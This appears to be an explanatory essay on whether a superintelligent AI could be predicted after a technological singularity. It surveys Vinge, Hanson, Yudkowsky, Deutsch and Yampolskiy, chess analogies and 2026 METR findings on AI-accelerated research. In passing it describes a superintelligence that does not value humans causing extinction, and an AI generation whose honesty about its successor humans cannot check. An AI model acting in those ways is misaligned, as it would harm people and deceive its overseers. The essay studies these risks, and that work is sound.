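# Whether a superintelligent AI could be predicted after a technological singularity, and by whom

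## What would have to be predicted, and by whom

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every cognitive domain, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every human. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about how well anyone could predict what such a system would be able to do and what it would then do. Some think nobody can know anything useful in advance. Others think people could foresee roughly where things would end up but not the steps on the way. Some think physics and general reasoning about agents already give outsiders real predictions, while others think only people able to build a superintelligence could make a sensible guess.

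Much of the discussion goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In 1965, Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is itself an intellectual activity. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a term that now means AI systems designing successively better AI systems at a rising pace.

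The first step alone does not guarantee a rising pace. Suppose each gain in ability makes possible a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, a first gain of one unit leads to a half, then a quarter, and the total never passes two units. If *r* is 1.5, every round adds more than the one before, and growth continues until it reaches the limits of hardware or physics. *r* rises as better AI speeds the search for improvements, and falls as the easy improvements run out. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* describes the classic version as a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, the data and the techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. Other parts of AI development could feed back in a similar way.

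The technological singularity is the hypothetical transition that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had discussed how accelerating technical progress seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Some later authors, following the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, include unpredictability in the definition. Others, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, do not. Kurzweil extends his trend curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, which assumes that some things beyond that point are predictable. Whether anyone can predict past a singularity is a substantive question only if the definition leaves it open, because a definition that includes unpredictability already answers it.

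### Capabilities, goals, actions and outcomes

A novice playing a chess master might try to predict the master's capabilities, goals or particular actions, or the outcome of the game. A prediction about capabilities might be that the master can win an ending with one extra pawn. The novice can make this prediction from the master's record without understanding how the master wins such endings. A prediction about goals concerns what the master is trying to bring about. Usually this is a win, but a master playing a child might be aiming for an instructive game, or trying to lose without the child noticing. A prediction about particular actions might be that the master will move a knight to f5 on move 19. A prediction about the outcome might be that the master will win.

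A novice who cannot predict a chess master's next move can still predict with confidence that the master will win. This prediction requires only that the master is much stronger than the opponent and wants to win. If the novice is wrong about the master's goal, the prediction fails even if the novice judged the master's strength perfectly. Vinge's principle is the claim that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a domain where it is smarter. It applies to the master's moves and does not rule out predicting the result.

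The same division applies to predictions about a superintelligence. They can concern its capabilities (whether it could design a working vaccine from a virus's genome), its goals (whether it would want to), its actions (which experiment it would run first), or the outcomes (whether people still govern themselves fifty years later). Much of the disagreement arises because people who say "unpredictable" mean the actions, while the people who reply are thinking of the outcomes.

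In some respects, the chess example makes predicting a superintelligence look easier than it would be. The novice knows from custom what the master is probably trying to do, whereas the goals of a future AI system would depend on how somebody trained it and how well the training worked. The novice also sees the whole board and knows every legal move, but nobody has a comparable list of the moves open to a superintelligence.

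### Prediction as probability

A prediction only has to assign probabilities that are more accurate than an uninformed guess. The physicist Michael Nielsen made this point in a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's ideas, using the 1996 American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Nobody could be sure beforehand that Clinton would win, but it would be odd to call the result unpredictable when anyone who followed the polls had good reason to think he would probably win.

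The Brier score is a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, and someone who gives 90% to events that happen nine times in ten scores 0.09. Someone who gives 100% to events that happen seven times in ten is right most of the time but scores 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

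Even a novice can partly predict a chess master's moves. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so a blind guess has about a 3% chance of being right. A novice who notices that the master's queen is under attack can put most of the probability on the few moves that save it. This works much better than guessing blindly, although the novice still could not reliably name the exact move.

Forecasts are harder to judge when there is no agreed list of possible outcomes. A chess game has three results, but the future can be divided in many ways. Someone who divides it into "humans stay in charge" and "humans do not" might, knowing nothing else, give the first a 50% chance, while someone who lists five scenarios, with humans in charge in only one, might give it 20%. Neither number is a better baseline, so it can be unclear what a forecast has to beat. Scoring forecasts also requires many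 cases, and a singularity would presumably happen once. Evidence about whether people can predict a superintelligence therefore has to come from substitutes, such as programs that already surpass humans at one game and the record of forecasts about existing AI models.

### The possible predictors

An outsider has only public information, while an insider has access to a developer's unpublished models, tests and plans. A builder is a person or organisation able to create the system. People often treat insiders and builders as the same because the staff of an AI company tend to be both, but having access is different from being able to build the system.

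Having inside information about an AI model is different from being able to build one, as a recent case shows. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent about eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. This access made METR an insider for the study but did not enable it to build Claude. Conversely, an engineer at OpenAI, a rival developer, may have helped to build several of the world's strongest models and still know no more about Anthropic's unreleased ones than the public does.

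Access to nonpublic information changed how much Anthropic's AI development appeared to be accelerating. METR read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that Anthropic's public models alone could support a case for a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but he thought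 the case failed once the unreleased models were included.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outside readers therefore have METR's judgement but little of the evidence behind it. Even with access to the redacted material, METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure which was right.

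No single employee can build a leading AI model. It takes an organisation with computing power, data and the know-how of many people. Being able to build a system is also different from being able to perform as well as it does. Chess coaches, for example, regularly train players who go on to beat them.

The remaining candidate predictors are AI systems themselves. A smarter agent is presumably hard to predict because of the capability gap between it and the predictor. During an intelligence explosion, each generation of systems would design the next, so the predictor with the smallest gap would be the generation just before. Humans could ask that generation what its successor will do, as a chess novice might ask a strong club player what a master is planning. The answer would help if the earlier system were both competent and honest, but humans would have only limited means of checking either.

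### Where AI stands in late 2026

Experts do not agree that any existing AI system is superintelligent. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published by the defence news site Defense One on 19 November 2026, reports that some experts think one may arrive as soon as 2027. AI systems now do more of the research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper published on 28 September 2026, whose authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper cites Anthropic's own report that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff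 days.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It reports that some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

METR's findings at Anthropic are the most direct evidence available on this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae reports that METR put that share at around 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty.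 Human researchers still run the process and use the models mainly as assistants.

Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about twelve times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster individual does not make a whole company proportionally faster. METR also listed weaknesses in the estimate of 1.9. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. However, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its view several times during the work and had no confidence in the conclusion.

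Sources disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has begun, partly because some use the term loosely. The September paper treats one as a possibility in which automation "could" compress years of progress into months or less. *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), an account of the paper by the Greek outlet InfoCom, notes that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research might slow or prevent it. Clark, who signed the paper in a personal capacity, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said much the same in July, but added that he saw a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Neither claim fits the stricter definition, which requires greater-than-human intelligence to exist first.

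Not all forecasters expect an intelligence explosion soon. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Naam (2026), argued in late September that none was imminent. He wrote before METR published, and several forecasters have since moved their dates forward. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* still put the chance of a system that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 somewhat below 50%. On 20 November, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economics writer Smith (2026), described a debate in San Francisco over whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, is near.

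"Near" seems the right word to argue over. METR's numbers are decent evidence that the feedback loop exists and has some effect at one company, but they do not establish the value of *r*. A loop that doubles the pace of research and then runs short of easy improvements would have produced much the same data up to October 2026 as one that keeps accelerating.

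## The view that nothing useful can be known beyond the singularity

If the feedback loop in AI research kept accelerating, people might soon live alongside minds far better than their own. According to the unknowability claim, nobody can have useful knowledge of that world beforehand, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has such knowledge yet. Meteorologists in 1850 could not forecast the weather five days ahead, but satellites and computers later made it possible. If the unknowability claim is true, no comparable advance before the singularity could let people predict what follows it.

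Vinge first encountered the problem as a fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind, and the obvious sequel would have given a human the same enhancement. Vinge later recalled that when he tried something of the kind, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. An author can make a character seem quick by spending a month on a problem that the character solves in a second, but cannot give the character an idea that the author is incapable of having.

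In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983, Vinge turned this into a claim about the real future. He expected that humans would create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He thought science-fiction writers were already feeling the effect, because they needed something like a nuclear war to hold technology back if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

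Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that authors who tried to extrapolate technology carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their extrapolations now put it in the near future. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The essay also distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, but its thoughts would be the kind people have. "Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He evidently thought it would not, and that a strongly superhuman mind might be as far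 above humans as humans are above dogs. The unknowability claim is much more plausible for strongly superhuman minds than for weakly superhuman ones.

People often call Vinge's position the "event horizon" view, although his 1993 essay defines the singularity and describes the wall without using that phrase. LessWrong, a discussion site with a reference wiki, credits the name to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it for one of three schools of thought about the singularity. The phrase suggests a different limit on knowledge than "singularity" does. No signal from inside a black hole's event horizon can reach an observer outside, but general relativity still makes predictions about most of the interior. The theory stops giving sensible answers at the singularity, in the centre. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge said he had borrowed "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple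 model fails and a more complicated description is needed. That claim is weaker than unknowability, because it allows that somebody might find the more complicated description.

### Goldfish and insects

Vinge liked to compare humans facing a superintelligence to goldfish facing humans. The economist Robin Hanson thought this was a bad comparison. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment in 1998 so that Vinge's idea would be examined properly. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on a mailing list for two weeks in September.

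Hanson argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language, and theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and systems built for a few narrow jobs. A creature with that general ability can learn about minds unlike its own if it knows enough about minds. Hanson accepted that understanding the most capable new minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that humans could not develop these concepts or follow an explanation of them.

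I think Hanson's argument disposes of the goldfish as evidence.

If goldfish lack abstract thought, their failure to understand humans doesn't show how well a creature that has it could understand something smarter. But general language may not have been the last threshold of this kind. If there is another, humans would probably not notice what they were missing, any more than goldfish do. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, only a contrary intuition.

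In the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney argued that people might be able to predict the simple aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour that matter to them, much as insects predict humans. He asked what "understanding" could mean for an insect. Insects may not understand anything, but their instincts amount to a working model of the world. A butterfly's model has a category for large animals that might be dangerous, which includes humans. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so fleeing is a successful prediction in the butterfly's own terms. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better, and have lived off humans for millennia without any idea what humans are thinking.

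Finney's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers that humans could predict nothing because they would understand nothing. It gives less reason to think that people would acquire the right model. Insects got theirs over millions of years of encounters with large animals, as lineages with bad models died out, but humans have no past encounters with superintelligences to learn from. A model can also stop working when the smarter party does something new. Insects that circle a lamp all night are following instincts that served them well before there were lamps. Finney's examples are all species that survived, but the dodo, which had no instinct to flee from people, was extinct within about a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius in 1598.

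In a post of 19 September, Vinge wrote that the coming change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and jokingly offered the goldfish as an alternative. The chimpanzee is a harder case for Hanson because it does not simply lack the relevant abilities. Chimpanzees make tools and can anticipate what other chimpanzees will do, yet none could have foreseen farming.

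### Concepts that humans might be unable to form

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea of a further threshold more exact in a 1989 article about consciousness. He called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. A rat's mind may be closed to something that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to something that a human can. McGinn thought that humans were closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, and that more effort would not help them understand it, just as it would not help a monkey learn particle physics.

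McGinn's idea is the best philosophical support for the unknowability claim, although he was not writing about superintelligence. If a superintelligence chose its actions using concepts that humans cannot form, any list of scenarios that humans wrote would leave out whatever those concepts made possible, and humans could not tell how much was missing.

Even a careful forecast can fail because it lacks a concept that people could form but have not yet formed. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun could have been shining on the energy sources known to him. He thought it most probable that the Sun had not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certain that it had not done so for 500 million. The true figure is about 4.6 billion. His arithmetic was fine, but nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. He allowed for unknown sources of energy but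 could not judge how much difference they might make. A missing concept spoils only the predictions that depend on it, so Thomson was still right that the Sun has a finite supply of fuel and will run out.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that humans are subject to cognitive closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. If thinking is a kind of computation, humans could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking, using machines to make up for their slowness and poor memory.

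Damien Sullivan, one of the commentators in Hanson's discussion, had reached much the same conclusion in 1998. He wrote in *Re: The Singularity* that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". In his comment for Hanson, he compared the gap between people and a superintelligence to the gap between computers with different amounts of memory. He saw no evidence that a superintelligence would differ from humans in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human to hold in mind, and that if he was wrong, he might never find out.

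Even if Deutsch and Sullivan are right, people could be unable to predict a superintelligence. Their arguments concern whether humans could understand a discovery once someone explained it to them, but a forecaster needs to know something about the discovery before anyone has made it. Deutsch denies that anyone can predict the content of future knowledge, because whoever could do so would already have it. Someone could therefore accept all of his case against McGinn and still think that a world shaped by undiscovered knowledge is largely unpredictable.

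### The complexity barrier

Yudkowsky (1998) thought Sullivan was wrong even about understanding. In *Singularity Analysis*, he describes two barriers to understanding what lies beyond the singularity, complexity and simplicity, and the complexity barrier is his answer to Sullivan.

Yudkowsky's argument uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that is always in one of a fixed number of states and follows a table of rules for what to do in each. He imagined a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> states could produce. A person with unlimited paper and time could work through the rules one by one, but without understanding the program, just as a computer chip runs software without understanding it. A human brain has only about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so it could never represent the behaviour of the whole process,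 let alone notice anything interesting about it.

A process with many states can still be easy to understand. Sixty on-off switches have about 10<sup>18</sup> possible settings, but anyone can understand a counter that steps through them in order. Yudkowsky's condition excludes the counter, because a machine with a short table can reproduce it. His argument applies only to processes with no short exact description, and for those it looks correct. For such a process on sixty switches, a table would need about 60 bits per setting to specify the next one, or roughly 10<sup>20</sup> bits in total. A brain that stored a few bits at each synapse would hold less than 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

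It might still be possible to summarise such a process. If someone tosses a fair coin 10<sup>18</sup> times, the full record will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself, but anyone can predict before the first toss that the share of heads will almost certainly be within a few billionths of one half. Whether the number of heads is odd or even is also a very short summary, but it depends on every toss, so someone who has seen all but one of them can still only guess.

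The complexity barrier therefore puts only some short summaries out of reach, and whether people would need one of those depends on what they want to know about a superintelligence. The exact wording of its millionth message is probably unpredictable, like the answer to the odd-or-even question. Whether humans survive could be predictable or unpredictable. If the system had a goal incompatible with human life and the power to achieve it, many different plans would all end in human extinction. If several evenly matched systems were competing, the outcome might depend on a detail that nobody could foresee.

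Yudkowsky wrote that he might even bet that the behaviour visible to humans would follow a few simple rules. In his view, what happened to humanity would depend mostly on whether superintelligences still needed matter and energy, whether they considered humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, for example, everyone would die. He admitted that he had no idea what the answers were. Anyone can hold three yes-or-no questions in mind, so the obstacle to answering them is a lack of information about the system's goals, not the number of synapses in a human brain.

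Yudkowsky also argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind could write a short program that humans could read in full and still not understand, because too many of its parts interacted on too many levels. A few dozen components might be enough. Someone who memorized the program would still have to notice the important facts about it, and human intuition might not help. He compared this to a dog trained to move a Turing machine's symbols around. The dog would carry out the computation correctly without knowing what it was about.

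Sullivan and Hanson pointed out that groups of people already manage things no individual understands. Sullivan's examples were the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel. Counting synapses alone, ten thousand people would match Yudkowsky's figure of 10<sup>18</sup>. However, a group may still lack the concept it needs. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out that words are made of letters. Six billion people who together knew a trillion words but had never thought of letters would still be at a disadvantage to it.

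### The simplicity barrier

People usually imagine the future by taking the present and changing a few things. Yudkowsky thought this would fail because of the simplicity barrier. He traced human institutions, customs and feelings back through long chains of causes to evolution, the behaviour of ordinary matter, and game theory, meaning the strategic dealings of agents who compete and cooperate. A superintelligence that could build whatever it wanted from scratch would have no need to preserve any of this. Once the original causes stopped operating, everything that depended on them would disappear too.

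A forecast that superintelligent machines will drive down wages assumes that there will still be jobs, employers, money and people who need to earn a living. If none of these exist, wages will have neither fallen nor risen in the sense the forecaster meant, and the forecast will have been about the wrong things. This seems a more serious problem than the complexity barrier, because a forecaster with a perfect memory and unlimited computing power could make the same mistake.

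But the argument for the simplicity barrier relies on predictions. Yudkowsky listed evolution, ordinary physics and game theory as foundations that would "definitely" disappear. He expected deliberate design to replace evolution because a superintelligence would be better at it. He expected ordinary matter to be at risk because it is wasteful. A basketball in flight, for example, contains an enormous amount of potential computing power and uses almost none of it. These are claims about what a superintelligence could do and would want. Nobody can know that the foundations will disappear without knowing something important about the world after the singularity.

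Yudkowsky also accepted that humans might live on unchanged in a protected part of the new world. The old causes would still operate there, and ordinary knowledge of human beings would still apply. The simplicity barrier is therefore most useful as a warning about forecasts that implicitly assume present-day institutions. The later discussion of the builders-only claim covers Yudkowsky's test for identifying such forecasts. Forecasts based on the laws of physics, such as those Bostrom and Nielsen offered in the same discussion, do not make this mistake.

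### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of Hanson's commentators, pointed out that people used "singularity" for three separate ideas: that technological change would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arise, and that what came afterwards would be unpredictable. He thought it unfortunate that some people had put unpredictability into the definition, because this discouraged others from thinking about the subject at all. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers leaves unpredictability out and defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence.

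Bostrom's more important objection was practical. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can tell how present actions would affect it, so nobody has a reason to try to make the transition go well. Suppose a developer could spend an extra year testing a system before letting it design its successors. The long-term outcome is a reason to spend that year only if testing makes a good outcome more likely, and someone who accepts the unknowability claim cannot say whether it does.

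If nothing useful can be known beyond the singularity, then neither confident fear nor confident hope is justified. Giving a 90% chance to human extinction is a prediction, as is giving a 90% chance to the end of disease, and unknowability supports neither. It doesn't justify a cautious 50% either, since any such number depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Even calling the future "alien" goes too far, because that is also a claim about what the future will be like.

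One argument for caution still holds. If nobody can rule out extinction, a person who cares only about avoiding the worst possible outcome has a reason not to build a superintelligence, however unlikely extinction is. But this reasoning doesn't help anyone choose between ways of building one, because the worst possible outcome is the same for all of them. It would also have been of limited use to Vinge, who thought that competition would bring about the singularity if it was possible, even if every government feared it.

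Vinge wrote as though people could know at least a little about what would follow the singularity. In the 1993 essay he discussed both human extinction and immortality as possibilities. He also wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. He thought the best guesses about what came next would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. In his 1998 replies he called speculation about superhumans "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

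### Vinge's milder claim

In his replies to Hanson's commentators, Vinge set out what he called the mild form of his claim, which he thought very credible. It held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that such intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

He had not entirely given up the strong form, which his intuition still favoured, but he said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He now imagined a superhuman whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because so much of its thinking happened unconsciously. Such a mind is fairly easy to imagine, since humans already depend on unconscious processes for much of their thinking.

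On 7 September, after reading these replies, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson found little to object to in the milder wording but questioned the timing. He said most thoughtful people would agree that it is very hard to envision what humanity's descendants might become after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's radical suggestion was that a comparable change might take only a few years, and Hanson did not think Vinge had given much of an argument for it.

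Vinge repeated his two points on the mailing list nine days later. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) added that these points placed no restriction on what the post-human world would be like, and that he enjoyed speculating about it even though he felt he had no business doing so. He also ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked a very sudden transition as most likely, followed by no singularity at all because people never learned to manage complex software.

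The milder claim does not rule out useful forecasts. It implies that people would understand progress after the singularity less well than they understood earlier technological changes, but Vinge did not say how much less, or whether some questions would be easier to answer than others.

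## The view that outcomes can be predicted but exact actions cannot

Vinge's milder claim left open whether some questions about a superintelligence would be easier to answer than others. Yudkowsky's two barriers had seemed to rule out much prediction, but by 2008 he was arguing that results are easier to predict than actions. A novice watching a chess master, for example, can more easily predict who will win than which moves the master will make.

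### Copying Deep Blue

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. If a weak player could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position, she could play Kasparov as well as Deep Blue did by making the moves she predicted. But a weak player would do much worse against him, so she cannot predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote, uses this example to derive Vinge's principle. Under this principle, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its exact moves to build something that played better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win, because they had written the rule it used to compare positions.

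The argument works outside chess wherever carrying out a choice is no harder than naming it. A chemist who could predict every drug molecule an AI system would propose could propose the same molecules. Tennis is different, because a spectator might know where a champion will aim and still be unable to hit the ball there. A person who predicted all of a superintelligence's decisions might also lack the money or machines to carry them out, but she would still be its equal at deciding what to do, and the principle is only about deciding.

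### The next move and the final result

Vingean uncertainty is Arbital's name for a person's state of mind when thinking about an agent smarter than herself. The more capable she thinks the agent is, the less confident she is of its exact actions and the more confident she is of their outcome.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates this view with the example of a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger doesn't know which way the driver will turn at each junction, but she knows they will reach the airport. She would expect the same result if they had started from another part of town and made completely different turns. Her prediction relies on believing that the driver wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

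Yudkowsky also imagined Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A novice trying to guess either man's next move can only pick the best move she can find, so in a given position she makes the same guess for both. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player changes how likely she thinks each result is, but not her predictions about single moves.

The Elo rating system, which chess federations use to rank players, shows how quickly a result becomes predictable. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

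1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. At a gap of 400 points, 10<sup>−1</sup> is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 could mean winning 91% of games and losing the rest, or winning 82% and drawing 18%. The figures below ignore draws, so the expected score is simply the chance of winning.

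Bits can measure both uncertainty about moves and uncertainty about results. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and each doubling of the number of equally likely possibilities adds one more. Thirty equally likely moves therefore have log<sub>2</sub>30, or about 4.9, bits of uncertainty. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the uncertainty is the sum of −*p* log<sub>2</sub>*p* over all of them, where *p* is the probability of each. If one of two possible results is 99% certain, this gives 0.014 + 0.066, or about 0.08 bits.

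| Rating gap | Chance that the stronger player wins | Uncertainty about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 76% | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 91% | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 99% | 0.08 bits |

A novice who thinks all thirty of the stronger player's possible moves are equally likely has 4.9 bits of uncertainty about the next one, whatever the rating gap. Over forty turns with thirty options each, her uncertainty about the whole series is close to 200 bits. A little skill reduces this only slightly. If she can pick out three moves that together have half the probability, and spreads the rest evenly over the other twenty-seven, she still has 4.2 bits of uncertainty per move.

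The table also shows that how well the winner can be predicted depends on the gap in strength between the players. Two equally strong programs are at the top of the table even if both are far stronger than any human, and a novice can predict the winner no better than by tossing a coin. Being certain that superintelligences will be extremely capable is therefore not enough to predict which of two rival superintelligences will prevail.

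*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* is part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. It states the first half of Vingean uncertainty without qualification: the smarter AI systems are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they do. Mr. G is a counterexample, because Kasparov is smarter at chess but the novice is equally uncertain about both men's moves. With thirty legal moves, uncertainty cannot exceed 4.9 bits, and a player who chose moves at random would produce that much. For a fixed list of options, then, unpredictability stops rising once the agent is well beyond the predictor. It could keep rising only if a smarter agent has options that the predictor has not thought of.

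### Unpredictable players who lose

Arbital illustrates the difference between skill and mere unpredictability with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. On each turn, a human player estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If she gives a knight move a 10% chance, RandomBlue plays it one time in ten. In any single position she is as uncertain about RandomBlue's move as about Deep Blue's, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue.

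She also reacts differently to a surprising move from each program. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought very unlikely, she concludes that the move is good for a reason she missed, and expects to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, she concludes that it was picked by chance and that she was right to think it was bad. So she believes that Deep Blue selects moves for their consequences, which her probabilities for its moves leave out. With unlimited computing power, she could have worked out those consequences herself, and her probabilities would leave nothing out.

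A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that stronger players could supply better probabilities for other versions of RandomBlue. If Kasparov supplied probabilities for his own moves, the program would presumably be very strong, though it would sometimes play a move he had considered and would have rejected. This suggests a graded version of Vinge's principle, in which the better someone can predict Deep Blue, the better a program that plays from those predictions will be. With perfect predictions, the program would play exactly like Deep Blue.

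Another reader, replying to *Belief in Intelligence*, thought there was nothing remarkable about predicting a result without the steps. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at 20°C, but nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. This seems right about the drive to the airport too. The driver's turns are unpredictable mainly because the passenger doesn't know the streets, and she could guess most of the turns with a map and a traffic report. Vinge's principle is about cases like Deep Blue, where a novice already sees the whole board and more information about the position would not help her. The thermostat is still a useful comparison, because its owner can predict the temperature only while the heater is powerful enough for the weather.

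### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville tried to turn Vinge's principle into a formal result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defined unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He then gave a short proof by contradiction for superintelligent systems:

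1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy's result extends the Deep Blue argument from chess moves to all decisions. He also called it "unknowability", but it is much weaker than the unknowability claim. He accepted that people could predict better than chance, and that they could usually predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting the intermediate steps.

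The contradiction follows only if the person can predict every decision. Suppose the weak player could predict each of Deep Blue's moves with 95% accuracy, and that her errors were independent. She would get all forty moves of a game right only about 13% of the time. In the other games she would play at least one move that Deep Blue would not have, and one bad move can lose a game against Kasparov. She could therefore foresee nearly everything Deep Blue did and still be a much weaker player. The subtitle of the paper's 2020 journal version limits the claim to "All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

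However, at least some of her errors must come where Deep Blue's extra skill matters. If she erred only between equally good moves, she would play as well as Deep Blue. Someone who could predict 95% of a superintelligence's decisions should therefore not assume that the other 5% are harmless.

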